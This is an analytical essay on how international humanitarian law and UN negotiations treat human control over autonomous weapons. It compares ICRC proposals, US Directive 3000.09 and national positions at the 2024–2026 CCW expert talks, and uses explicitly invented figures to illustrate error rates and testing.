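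The ICRC reached its present position in stages. Boulanin and colleagues (2020) described measures of control and left states to choose between binding rules, standards and good practice. A year later, the ICRC (2021) traced the risks of autonomous weapons to "difficulties in anticipating and limiting their effects", and it has asked for a treaty ever since. It set out its legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025. It followed this with draft clauses in August 2026, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

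In November 2026 the ICRC put the phrase "meaningful human control" in the headline of a statement, so its view overlaps with the one Article 36 began. But its 2024 submission accepts a treaty that never mentions human control as a requirement, provided the principle guides the drafting. The ICRC relies on specific limits to achieve what others expect to achieve with the phrase.

### What a commander has to foresee

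A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know in advance which strike to assess. The ICRC concludes that the commander has to assess every strike that could happen, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. For the hilltop, that means assessing one site over a short period. For the province, it means assessing every road, yard and field where the enemy might park a radar in the next nine hours, which no staff could do properly. Strict limits reduce the possible strikes to a number that a person can think through.

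The position paper also refines the 2020 study's account of when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues dated an attack from the weapon's activation, which allowed the whole search of the province to be treated as one long attack. The ICRC now counts each engagement as a separate attack and dates all of them from activation. A commander therefore has to judge each attack separately, rather than make one general judgement for nine hours of strikes, and has to do so before activating the weapon because nobody will be there to do it later.

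This addresses much of Roff and Moyes's worry that users will stretch the word "attack", but there is one exception. If several strikes serve a single objective, such as destroying an air-defence system made up of many radars, the commander may judge the value of each strike as part of the whole operation. The ICRC accepts this only if the operation is a finite event with defined limits.

Boulanin and colleagues set the standard of foresight at "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. Users don't have to understand all its inner workings, but they must know what the sensors measure, what will trigger a strike, and how darkness, weather or enemy decoys could change the result. The ICRC wants states to ban any weapon whose design makes such foresight impossible, because using one would be "tantamount to blind firing". It mainly has in mind software that keeps learning after launch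 and complex swarms whose joint behaviour nobody programmed.

### Three sets of measures

The first set of limits applies to the weapon. Planners can limit the types of target, the area, the running time and the number of strikes. They can also choose a smaller warhead or program a list of schools and hospitals that the weapon must not hit. If no operator can intervene in time, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup such as a battery that runs out permanently. As early as 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

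A force can also control the weapon's surroundings. At sea and in the air it can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio, and on land it can put up fences and signs. But fences and signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines instead of continuing to rely on such measures.

The ICRC's demands on this point have become stricter since 2024. Its submission that year asked for limits on place, time and situation, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". Its later position paper would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Read literally, this would rule out their use in an area containing a single farmhouse.

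Supervision is the third kind of measure. The ICRC asks for it "to the maximum extent feasible", which does not rule out weapons that no one can supervise.

It also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number needed to run robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

If a commander launches six munitions and each counts as one vehicle with one payload, the formula requires thirteen people. A force that buys autonomous weapons to save on personnel is unlikely to assign that many people.

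Boulanin and colleagues worked through hypothetical scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with a group of experts. They expected almost every use to need all three kinds of measure, but found no single mix that suited every case. When missiles arrive too fast for a supervisor to follow, a navy has to rely more on clearing the area and on a narrow target profile. Planners need tighter limits built into the weapon when an enemy may jam the radio link. In a few very predictable settings, a weapon that attacks only objects might need no supervision.

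The later papers allow fewer of these trade-offs. For example, the treaty the ICRC now proposes would prohibit weapons whose target profiles describe people, however closely those weapons were supervised.

### Objects that stay military

An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature. A hill can become a military objective because of where it is, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are sleeping there. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature.

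Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. While the soldiers are using it, the bus may be a lawful target. If a commander launches a weapon with that type of bus in its target profile, and the bus returns to its ordinary route before the weapon finds it, the weapon recognises the bus correctly and attacks civilians. More accurate recognition wouldn't prevent this, because the bus looks the same after its legal status changes.

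The ICRC therefore asks whether a target will probably keep the same legal classification from the weapon's activation to the strike, as a warship usually will. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to distinguish from civilian ones. A weapon set to find a particular submarine's signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one set to find utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well attack similar trucks full of people fleeing the fighting.

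The ICRC's rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature helps less with proportionality, since a radar next to a clinic is still military by nature. The rule also has a military drawback. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that both Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. An autonomous weapon could not attack such a vehicle under the rule, even while the vehicle was carrying soldiers into an assault. A person could still select the vehicle and attack it with another weapon, but that is difficult if the enemy is jamming the communications link. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained the restriction, and in August 2026 the ICRC asked negotiators to put it back.

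### Weapons that people trigger

The ICRC's other main demand is a ban on autonomous weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The bus takes hours to change status, but a soldier can do so in seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. The soldier is then *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and the law forbids attacking them.

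Sensors are badly suited to detecting this. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to raise it. Even the white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among the states that treat it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that treat it as a request to talk. Whether a civilian may be attacked can depend on motive, which no target profile contains. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to sell them keeps their protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts.

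The problem is worse if a force sends many such weapons over a battlefield. If none of them can recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, they may keep striking until nobody is left alive. The ICRC thinks this could violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also objects to the weapons on ethical grounds and fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

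The proposed ban would cover only weapons whose target profile describes people. A weapon that homes in on a tank's heat would remain legal because its profile describes a tank, even though it kills the crew. The 1997 landmine treaty makes the same distinction, banning mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines. This distinction is easy to apply, but it does little to protect a crew who want to surrender, because their tank still fits the profile.

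Wood rejects the legal case for bans of this kind. He argues that the rule of distinction governs how people use weapons, so it can't support a blanket prohibition of existing or near-future autonomous weapons. The law also allows an attacker to strike a military target knowing that civilians will be harmed, if the attack meets the rules of proportionality and precaution. Wood accepts that any soldier or machine that attacks people must be able to recognise and respond to an expressed intention to surrender. For wounded or unconscious enemies, he accepts limits that stop the weapon from attacking anyone who is not clearly still able to fight, as an alternative to recognising their condition.

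Wood's argument is persuasive as a reading of current law. The ICRC's wording is also more cautious than its conclusion. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, which falls short of saying that every such weapon is already illegal. But the ICRC is asking for new law, and treaties can forbid more than the general rules do. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them. Wood's argument shows that the ban would be a choice about risk, which states can't deduce from the rule of distinction alone.

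### An invented calculation

A simple model shows how the limits work together. Every figure in it is invented. Suppose a weapon searches an area for military vehicles and sometimes mistakes a civilian object for one:

expected mistaken attacks = civilian objects met per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × chance of a false match

If the weapon meets 2 civilian objects per square kilometre per hour and mistakes one in a thousand for a target, a one-hour search of 10 square kilometres produces an average of 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.02 mistaken attacks. A commander who ordered fifty such searches should expect about one mistaken attack. A single search covering ten times the area for ten times as long would produce a hundred times as many, or 2 on average.

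| Search | Objects per km² per hour | Area (km²) | Hours | Chance of a false match | Expected mistaken attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and short | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Large and long | 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Small and short, over a town in heavy rain | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Very large and long, over open sea | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 24 | 0.001 | 0.0024 |

The last two rows show why no area or duration is safe in itself. The search over the town is as small and short as the first one, but it produces a thousand times as many mistakes because there is more to hit and the rain makes the sensor less reliable. The search over the sea covers a hundred times the area of the town search and lasts a day, yet it is the safest of the four. A treaty that allowed "ten square kilometres for one hour" everywhere would permit the search over the town and forbid the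 one over the sea.

Each set of measures acts on a different part of the formula. Limits on the weapon reduce the area and the hours, and clearing civilians reduces the number of objects. Supervision adds another factor, the share of mistakes that the operator fails to stop. The type of target affects the chance of a false match. If one civilian object in a hundred is a bus and the profile includes buses, that chance is at least 0.01 however good the camera is. The large search then produces 20 mistaken attacks instead of 2.

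A cap on the number of strikes works differently, because it holds even if every other figure is wrong. Suppose the planners of the large search allow three strikes. If the area turns out to be on an evacuation route, with 50 objects per square kilometre per hour, the cap limits mistaken attacks to three, where the formula would otherwise predict 50. The total harm can't exceed three times the worst that one warhead can do, though that may still be terrible. If the worst case is hitting a bus with 40 people on board, the limit is 120 deaths.

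A cap on the number of strikes doesn't make any one strike more likely to be right. Harpy has a built-in cap of one, because it destroys itself when it attacks. If a similar single-use munition flew the large search, it would have a 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent, chance of making a mistaken attack, assuming that false matches occur independently and it finds no real target first. The cap also has to cover the whole operation, because fifty single-use munitions can make fifty mistaken attacks.

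The ICRC wants a limit on engagements but doesn't propose a number. In the closest precedent, the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, states agreed on a number for a comparable weapon. The treaty exempts a weapon from its ban only if it contains "fewer than ten explosive submunitions" and meets other conditions, including that each submunition must detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy or deactivate itself electronically.

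### Would the limits work in a war?

Commanders in a war don't have figures like these. They rarely know how many civilians will pass through an area, and their estimate of the chance of a false match comes from tests that may not resemble the battlefield. The ICRC treats this ignorance as a reason not to launch. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy vehicles could trigger it is already an indiscriminate attack. It also doesn't want a formula to make the decision, because weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires a person to judge values and circumstances. This is a good answer for a commander who knows nothing, but it is less helpful to one who knows something but not enough, which must be the usual case. For that commander, the cap and the restriction on targets are the most useful limits, because they don't require an estimate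 of civilian traffic.

Conditions can also change after launch. Boulanin and colleagues say that where there is a clear risk of this, users must be able to supervise the weapon and intervene. If an enemy jams the link, users lose that ability, and only the limits that work without a link remain, such as a narrow target profile, a short running time and self-destruction. None of these would detect a family that stops its car beside the radar. Keeping civilians out of the area would protect them, but a force can do that far more easily around its own ship than in enemy-held territory.

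A third objection is that the limits defeat the purpose of the weapon. Armed forces gain most from autonomy when the target is moving, its location is unknown and the communications link is jammed, which is also when a small area, a short flight and constant supervision are hardest to accept. The ICRC replies that its limits are close to current military practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under supervision. Earlier bans on weapons that target people did not stop states from developing anti-vehicle mines or lasers to use against equipment. The ICRC adds that the duty of precaution may already require a commander to choose a different weapon if one is available that lets a person intervene and would reduce harm to civilians.

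The argument from existing practice is getting weaker because, as the ICRC itself reports, militaries are investing more in swarms, loitering munitions and weapons for a wider range of targets. The better argument is that a commander who can't anticipate what a weapon will strike may not lawfully launch it, however useful it would be. This supports limits on area, time and targets. It doesn't support excluding every civilian from the area, because, as Wood says, the law allows some civilian harm. The ICRC would need states to agree to a new rule for that part of its proposal.

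Better technology could also reduce the number of mistaken attacks. If the chance of a false match fell from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the large search would produce 0.02 mistaken attacks, the same as the small search did at the old rate. Some of the experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted think commanders could then relax the limits, because the limits only compensate for the shortcomings of present machines. Others think the law requires a person to judge each attack in its context, however good the machine is. Even with a lower error rate, the commander wouldn't know who will be standing near the radar in the sixth hour. Both groups accepted the three sets of measures as a minimum for now.

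## The view that commanders need judgement and no fixed standard of control

Several military powers reject a general requirement of human control. At a UN consultation in May 2025, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while Britain, Germany, Brazil, Australia and others supported it. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, written by Varella (2025) for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, records the arguments. The United States wants commanders and operators to use their judgement and be accountable for the attack, but it objects to a rule that fixes how much control over the weapon they must have.

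### The case against a general standard

IHL sets out what attackers must achieve, but it has no separate rule requiring them to control the weapon in a particular way. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the UN experts, U.S. officials called this law "a robust and coherent framework" for the new technology. They didn't want to write down conclusions that later inventions would make obsolete. In 2025 they added that controlling a weapon is one of several ways to comply with the law.

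A test of control can also give the wrong answer. The war criminal in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example would pass because they have meaningful control over the weapon, while a ship's crew who lawfully fire at an incoming missile could fail because they can't call their own missile back. But nobody proposes control as the only test, so these cases support treating control as a means to lawful attacks rather than abandoning it.

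The Americans also argue that the right human role depends on the weapon and the mission. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from West Point's centre for the law of war, gives the example of a defence against drones, which may need less human input during the fight than a loitering munition over a city. Most supporters of human control accept this, which is why they call for "context-appropriate" human control. The argument therefore rules out requiring the same level of control for every weapon, but not requiring whatever level the circumstances call for.

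The United States replies that such a duty would be too vague to help. In the consultation, the US delegates called it "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state". They would rather spell out what each existing rule of IHL requires and agree on specific measures for meeting it.

More manual control can also make an attack less accurate. A homing missile corrects its course many times a second, while a person steering one by hand works from a delayed picture of a moving target. People misidentify targets too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-powered scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters in the same direction. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and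 two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants a person, informed by the machine, to make the decision. The case supports automating the first two of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, acquiring and analysing information. It doesn't show that decisions to attack improve when no person makes them at the time.

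Commanders must foresee a weapon's effects before launch even when the weapon is more accurate, and they must learn the effects of a new weapon mainly from testing.

### Russia, Israel and Britain

Russia objects to a common standard but not to the word "control". It told the 2025 consultation that people can exercise control by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and by stepping in or deactivating the weapon. These measures are close to the ICRC's, but Russia would let each state choose among them. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate calls human control important for complying with IHL but sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States at least wants states to agree on what the law requires in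 detail, while Russia's position would leave them little to agree on.

Israel joined the other two in opposing the phrase, although Varella records no separate Israeli argument against it. Israel also wanted the description of these weapons to include the ability to identify a target as well as to select and engage it. The United States supported the change, but Austria objected that it would exclude most loitering munitions.

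Britain agrees with the United States that IHL does not explicitly require human control, but considers control essential to complying with IHL. British delegates say that people use control to intervene throughout a weapon's life, from design to use, and to limit its effects.

This life-cycle argument includes design decisions because commanders can't always reverse them on the day of an attack. An engineer who leaves out the radio link, for example, has already decided that no operator will call the weapon back. France similarly argued that humans exercise control through the weapon's programming, the rules of engagement and the mission's limits in time and space, with direct control added in some situations.

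When control is spread over many years, the designer, tester, buyer and planner may each make a reasonable choice without any of them considering the place where the weapon strikes. Human Rights Watch told the same consultation that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because proportionality depends on circumstances that change quickly. Britain's version partly meets this objection because it also requires people to make informed judgements about the context and to control the weapon's effects in use.

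British policy uses both sides' terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes one Ministry of Defence document calling for "appropriate human oversight" and another calling for "meaningful human control". Australia accepts the disputed phrase "meaningful human control" as a compromise but shares the American view that the law contains no separate duty of control. The gap may be even narrower in practice, because American policy also regulates weapons from design to use.

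### Directive 3000.09

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that this wording had not changed since the first version. The directive's glossary defines ordinary words such as "operator", but it does not define this phrase.

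The 2023 text of the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop. Officials who worked on that update wrote in War on the Rocks to correct both misunderstandings, but the second persists. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS news report, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

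On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed January 2023 as the latest revision, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is the latest known to be public.

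Under that text, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. The human-machine interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, report the system's status, and give operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

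The Lieber Institute's commentary goes further, claiming that operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The directive requires this only of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Its general definition of an autonomous weapon also covers munitions that nobody can recall. For weapons that use AI, the directive adds an ethical principle calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it doesn't specify whether this must be possible after a munition is launched.

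The June memorandum could make the policy stricter. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this would require a loitering munition to keep a working communications link throughout its flight. The American government would then require more control from its own forces than it was willing to accept as a general standard in 2025.

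### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces may use it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, the under secretary for research in the first, and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

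In the first review, officials mostly assess plans. They check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects other than the target, and that there is a plan for testing. Before the second review, the developers must demonstrate that people can exercise judgement with the actual interface, training and doctrine. They must also test the weapon under realistic conditions and show that they can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. Lawyers examine the weapon at both reviews.

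Four kinds of use are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing or legal review.

| Exempt use | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Weapons that will work only semi-autonomously | A missile for attacking a tank column that an operator has picked |
| Supervised defence of crewed vehicles, ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attack, with only objects as targets | Phalanx on a warship |
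| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or ships, with only objects as targets | The same gun on a ship without a crew |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | A jammer that disables a drone's electronics |

Amoroso and Tamburrini left it unclear whether their exception for defensive weapons covers a ship without a crew, but the directive expressly exempts a gun on such a ship from senior review.

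The first exemption probably matters most. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only what an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A Harpy bought solely for launches like the one at the hilltop could therefore arguably avoid the senior review. The directive also counts some munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow tactics that make it likely only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. The classification can then depend on the crew's instructions for using the weapon.

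*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points to another gap in the definition. People usually read it as covering the drone or the missile, but the software that assigns targets to many drones may be selecting those targets. CSIS wants the update to include such software explicitly.

An approved weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the review process stops a weapon, because officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon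 reviews* (2023).

### What a clean test record can prove

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, including against enemies who adapt, but gives no figure. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research is to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

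Simple statistics show how much testing a threshold would take. Suppose a weapon makes a mistake in a fraction p of trials. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that would have made such a run only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

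| Trials without a mistake | 95% upper bound on the mistake rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

To show a mistake rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If they see one mistake, they need roughly 4,700 trials in all. A weapon that is only just good enough, with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials and so failing the test. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000.

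The earlier example of searching 100 square kilometres used an invented false-match rate of one civilian object in a thousand. Establishing even that rate would take 3,000 encounters with civilian objects without a false match, and these would have to involve different objects in different conditions. If the software tends to get a given truck either always right or always wrong, a hundred pictures each of thirty trucks provide little more evidence than thirty trials.

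The conditions also have to be representative. If testers run 2,900 of the trials in dry weather and 100 in rain, the bound for rain is about 3 in 100, even though the bound for all the trials together is much lower.

An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. Testers calculate error rates as if mistakes were random, but an air-defence crew that finds a decoy that fools the seeker will use it again the next day. The average from last year's trials then predicts very little. The directive tells testers to include realistic countermeasures, which should catch known tricks but can't cover those the enemy hasn't thought of yet.

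New surroundings cause errors even without an enemy. Suppose 1 per cent of the cases the weapon meets in war are of a kind missing from the tests, and it gets half of them wrong. Those cases alone add 5 mistakes per 1,000 encounters, five times the bound that the 3,000 error-free trials seemed to establish. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Testers may not know which answer to mark as correct in such a case.

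It is unclear whether a weapon's old trials still count after a software update. Strictly, a changed program is a new weapon with no test record. A test range that managed 100 trials a day would need a month to complete 3,000, so if engineers issued a new version every month, each version would be replaced as its tests finished. After a change, the directive requires testers to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible, and to run additional tests on each new or revised operating state. A full retest is possible but not automatic. This is sensible if engineers can show that a change affects only one part of the program, as they may be able to do with fixed rules. That is harder to show with a retrained image classifier, because learning to recognise a new truck can alter how the software treats trucks it already recognised. The requirement that weapons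 be quick to reprogram also makes updates more frequent.

Live trials are scarce, and a computer can simulate a million overnight. But the real mistake rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the rate at which simulation and reality disagree. If engineers repeat 300 live trials in the simulator and every result matches, the disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. A million simulated runs without a mistake don't lower that limit unless engineers have another reason to trust the model, such as well-understood radar physics. Simulation is more useful for finding failures. Testers can use it to search combinations of weather, angle and decoy, then try the worst ones on the range.

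Staged fielding is the better reply. A force can start where mistakes do little harm, or keep a person approving every attack, and give the weapon more freedom as its record grows. CSIS recommends something similar, with analysis after each mission while autonomy expands. Real attacks would build that record slowly, since a navy that fired a weapon thirty times a year would need a century to reach 3,000. But a force could also fly the sensor unarmed over ordinary traffic, record everything it would have attacked, and collect thousands of encounters with civilian vehicles fairly quickly. The results would apply only to that traffic in that region, so the force would have to start again, at least in part, when it moved from the coast to a city.

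Defenders of the American position can also argue that the machine should be compared with human soldiers. Nobody has shown that tired soldiers make fewer than one mistake in 1,000 decisions. If people got one in fifty of the same cases wrong, about 150 trials without an error would be enough to show that a machine did better. This is a fair point, and it makes testing much more manageable for well-defined tasks. But a software error is present in every copy. Ramos's mistake happened once, on one ridge, whereas a thousand munitions with the same flaw can repeat it until someone notices.

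### Who decides what is appropriate?

An obvious objection to "appropriate levels of human judgment" is that the state using the weapon decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive left its key terms ambiguous and kept the waivers. At the September 2026 meeting, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. The American delegates had made nearly the same complaint about "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but it applies at least as well to the word "appropriate" in their own standard.

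They answer that the word applies alongside other constraints. IHL sets the outer limit for every state, whatever its policy. Within that limit, the 2020 statement relied on a clear chain of command, military discipline, rigorous testing and training, and procedures against which a state can judge its commanders. It also called for lawyers to review modified weapons and significantly different ways of using old ones. In September 2026 the United States proposed that states voluntarily share how they implement their obligations.

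These measures constrain an individual officer much more than they constrain the state. An officer who uses a weapon in a way that the training and doctrine don't allow has broken a definite rule, and a court martial can identify which one. But the same department writes the doctrine, approves the weapon, grants the waiver and decides what to publish.

The US Senate's defence bill for this year would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

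"Meaningful control" can be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate judgement", and outsiders can check a state's conduct more easily against specific measures than against either phrase. The most useful part of the United States' position is that it has asked for such measures throughout the UN talks. However, its own directive contains few measurable requirements, since it sets no maximum area, flight time or rate of mistaken attacks.

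## Where the views part: the wording negotiated at the United Nations

From 2024 to 2026, the UN expert group tried to fit these positions into a single text. It met formally for 30 days and worked on a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The group decides by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 members could block a phrase. It adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, which officially counted as 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock to let the talks continue.

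The requirement for human control was stronger in the early drafts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer contained that ban. It still prohibited LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Its provisions on the human role stated only that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for lawful use, and listed measures that states "should" take.

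Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before it starts. This question lay behind much of the later debate, and delegates were still arguing about it in the last week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026.

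### Which weapons the text covers

The December text described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fit this description if someone had set the target's parameters beforehand. The 2026 drafts added an exclusion for systems used in attacks where the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets".

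Delegates argued over the word "can". In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning of 1 September, Israel and Greece prefer to speak of components that operate together "to identify, select and engage", while Norway, Canada and Belgium join Britain in asking for "can". A manufacturer could treat "to" as a test of purpose, and argue that it built a munition for attacks under an operator's eye and that the unsupervised mode was an extra. Ireland had already objected to the phrase "designed to" as a loophole. (Software produced these transcripts, and in the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August Ireland's phrase appears as "design 2".)

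The chair settled the point a few hours before the report's adoption. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals about purpose or primary function. By this test, a Mini Harpy fits the description even if its maker sells it as an operator-controlled weapon, because it can also search and attack unsupervised.

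States also disagreed about the word "lethal" in LAWS. Israel, Greece, Japan and South Korea wanted the description to include "with lethal force". Belgium feared that this would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones, and several states could accept Switzerland's shorter "with force". New Zealand pointed out that lethality could describe what a weapon is able to do, whether or not a particular use kills anyone. The chair's recorded reading seems to follow this idea, because he applied "is capable of" to the manner of engagement as well.

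The exclusion was harder to agree on. Norway took it to cover one highly individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a group that shares a place and time, such as a convoy of tanks on a particular road. It would not count three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield as a group. Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted to move the word "specific" so that the text read "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that a person would then need to have chosen each target in the group, whereas a "specific group" might let the machine pick individuals from a broader category.

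The chair kept his word order and recorded the group's understanding that the personnel must have determined the grouping themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a category, and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the system remains a LAWS. The American directive makes a similar distinction for "semi-autonomous" weapons and separates the two Harpy launches in the same way. The search of the province falls inside the characterisation, and the attack on the hilltop radar probably falls outside it.

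His explanation covered who chose the group but not when the weapon would strike. Ireland had argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Brazil feared that states would exempt a weapon because someone had named its target, even if the conditions of the strike were completely unknown. Britain offered to add the "circumstances of engagement" to what people must determine, and the United States offered to add the "timing of attack".

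Israel replied that a person who has determined the target has already made the critical judgement. China objected that weapons with passive triggers have existed since the First World War. No operator can know exactly when one will go off, so a timing test would make the definition cover many non-autonomous weapons. Singapore added that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, only anticipate them.

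Israel's point holds for a missile that reaches a known bridge in four minutes. It is much weaker for a munition that circles for nine hours waiting for a particular truck, because by the end the truck may be parked outside a school. China and Singapore were right that people can't fix the exact moment or circumstances, but that is a reason to ask for reasonable limits on both, which Brazil and Ireland would probably have accepted.

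The characterisation now combines a test of what the machine can do with an exclusion that depends on what people decided before a particular attack. The same Harpy can therefore count as a LAWS on one mission but not on the next, and an inspector could not tell the difference by examining the hardware.

### Why the order of three words mattered

In August the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". He explained that some delegations found the wording unclear when "human" stood directly before "control". The main sentence also no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph listed factors to consider, such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The American delegates saw that paragraph as a chance to spell out what others had meant by "context-appropriate". For Sweden and Belgium these changes were further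 concessions, because they had wanted "meaningful human control" and had accepted the December phrase as a compromise.

Israel supported the new word order because the old phrase, read as a single concept, strongly suggested that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. The United States argued that militaries have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these controls put human judgements into effect. Britain's delegate argued similarly, calling human mechanisms "only one facet of the broader set of controls" and saying that the essential thing was to keep human judgement in applying the law (United Nations, 2026, afternoon transcript).

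Pakistan answered that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". If the text attached "human" only to judgement, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Egypt worried that a state would call a system compliant because of its technical controls and treat judgement as an afterthought. Norway was also "very skeptical" and wanted the text to make clear that people interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and can then direct and limit the weapon accordingly.

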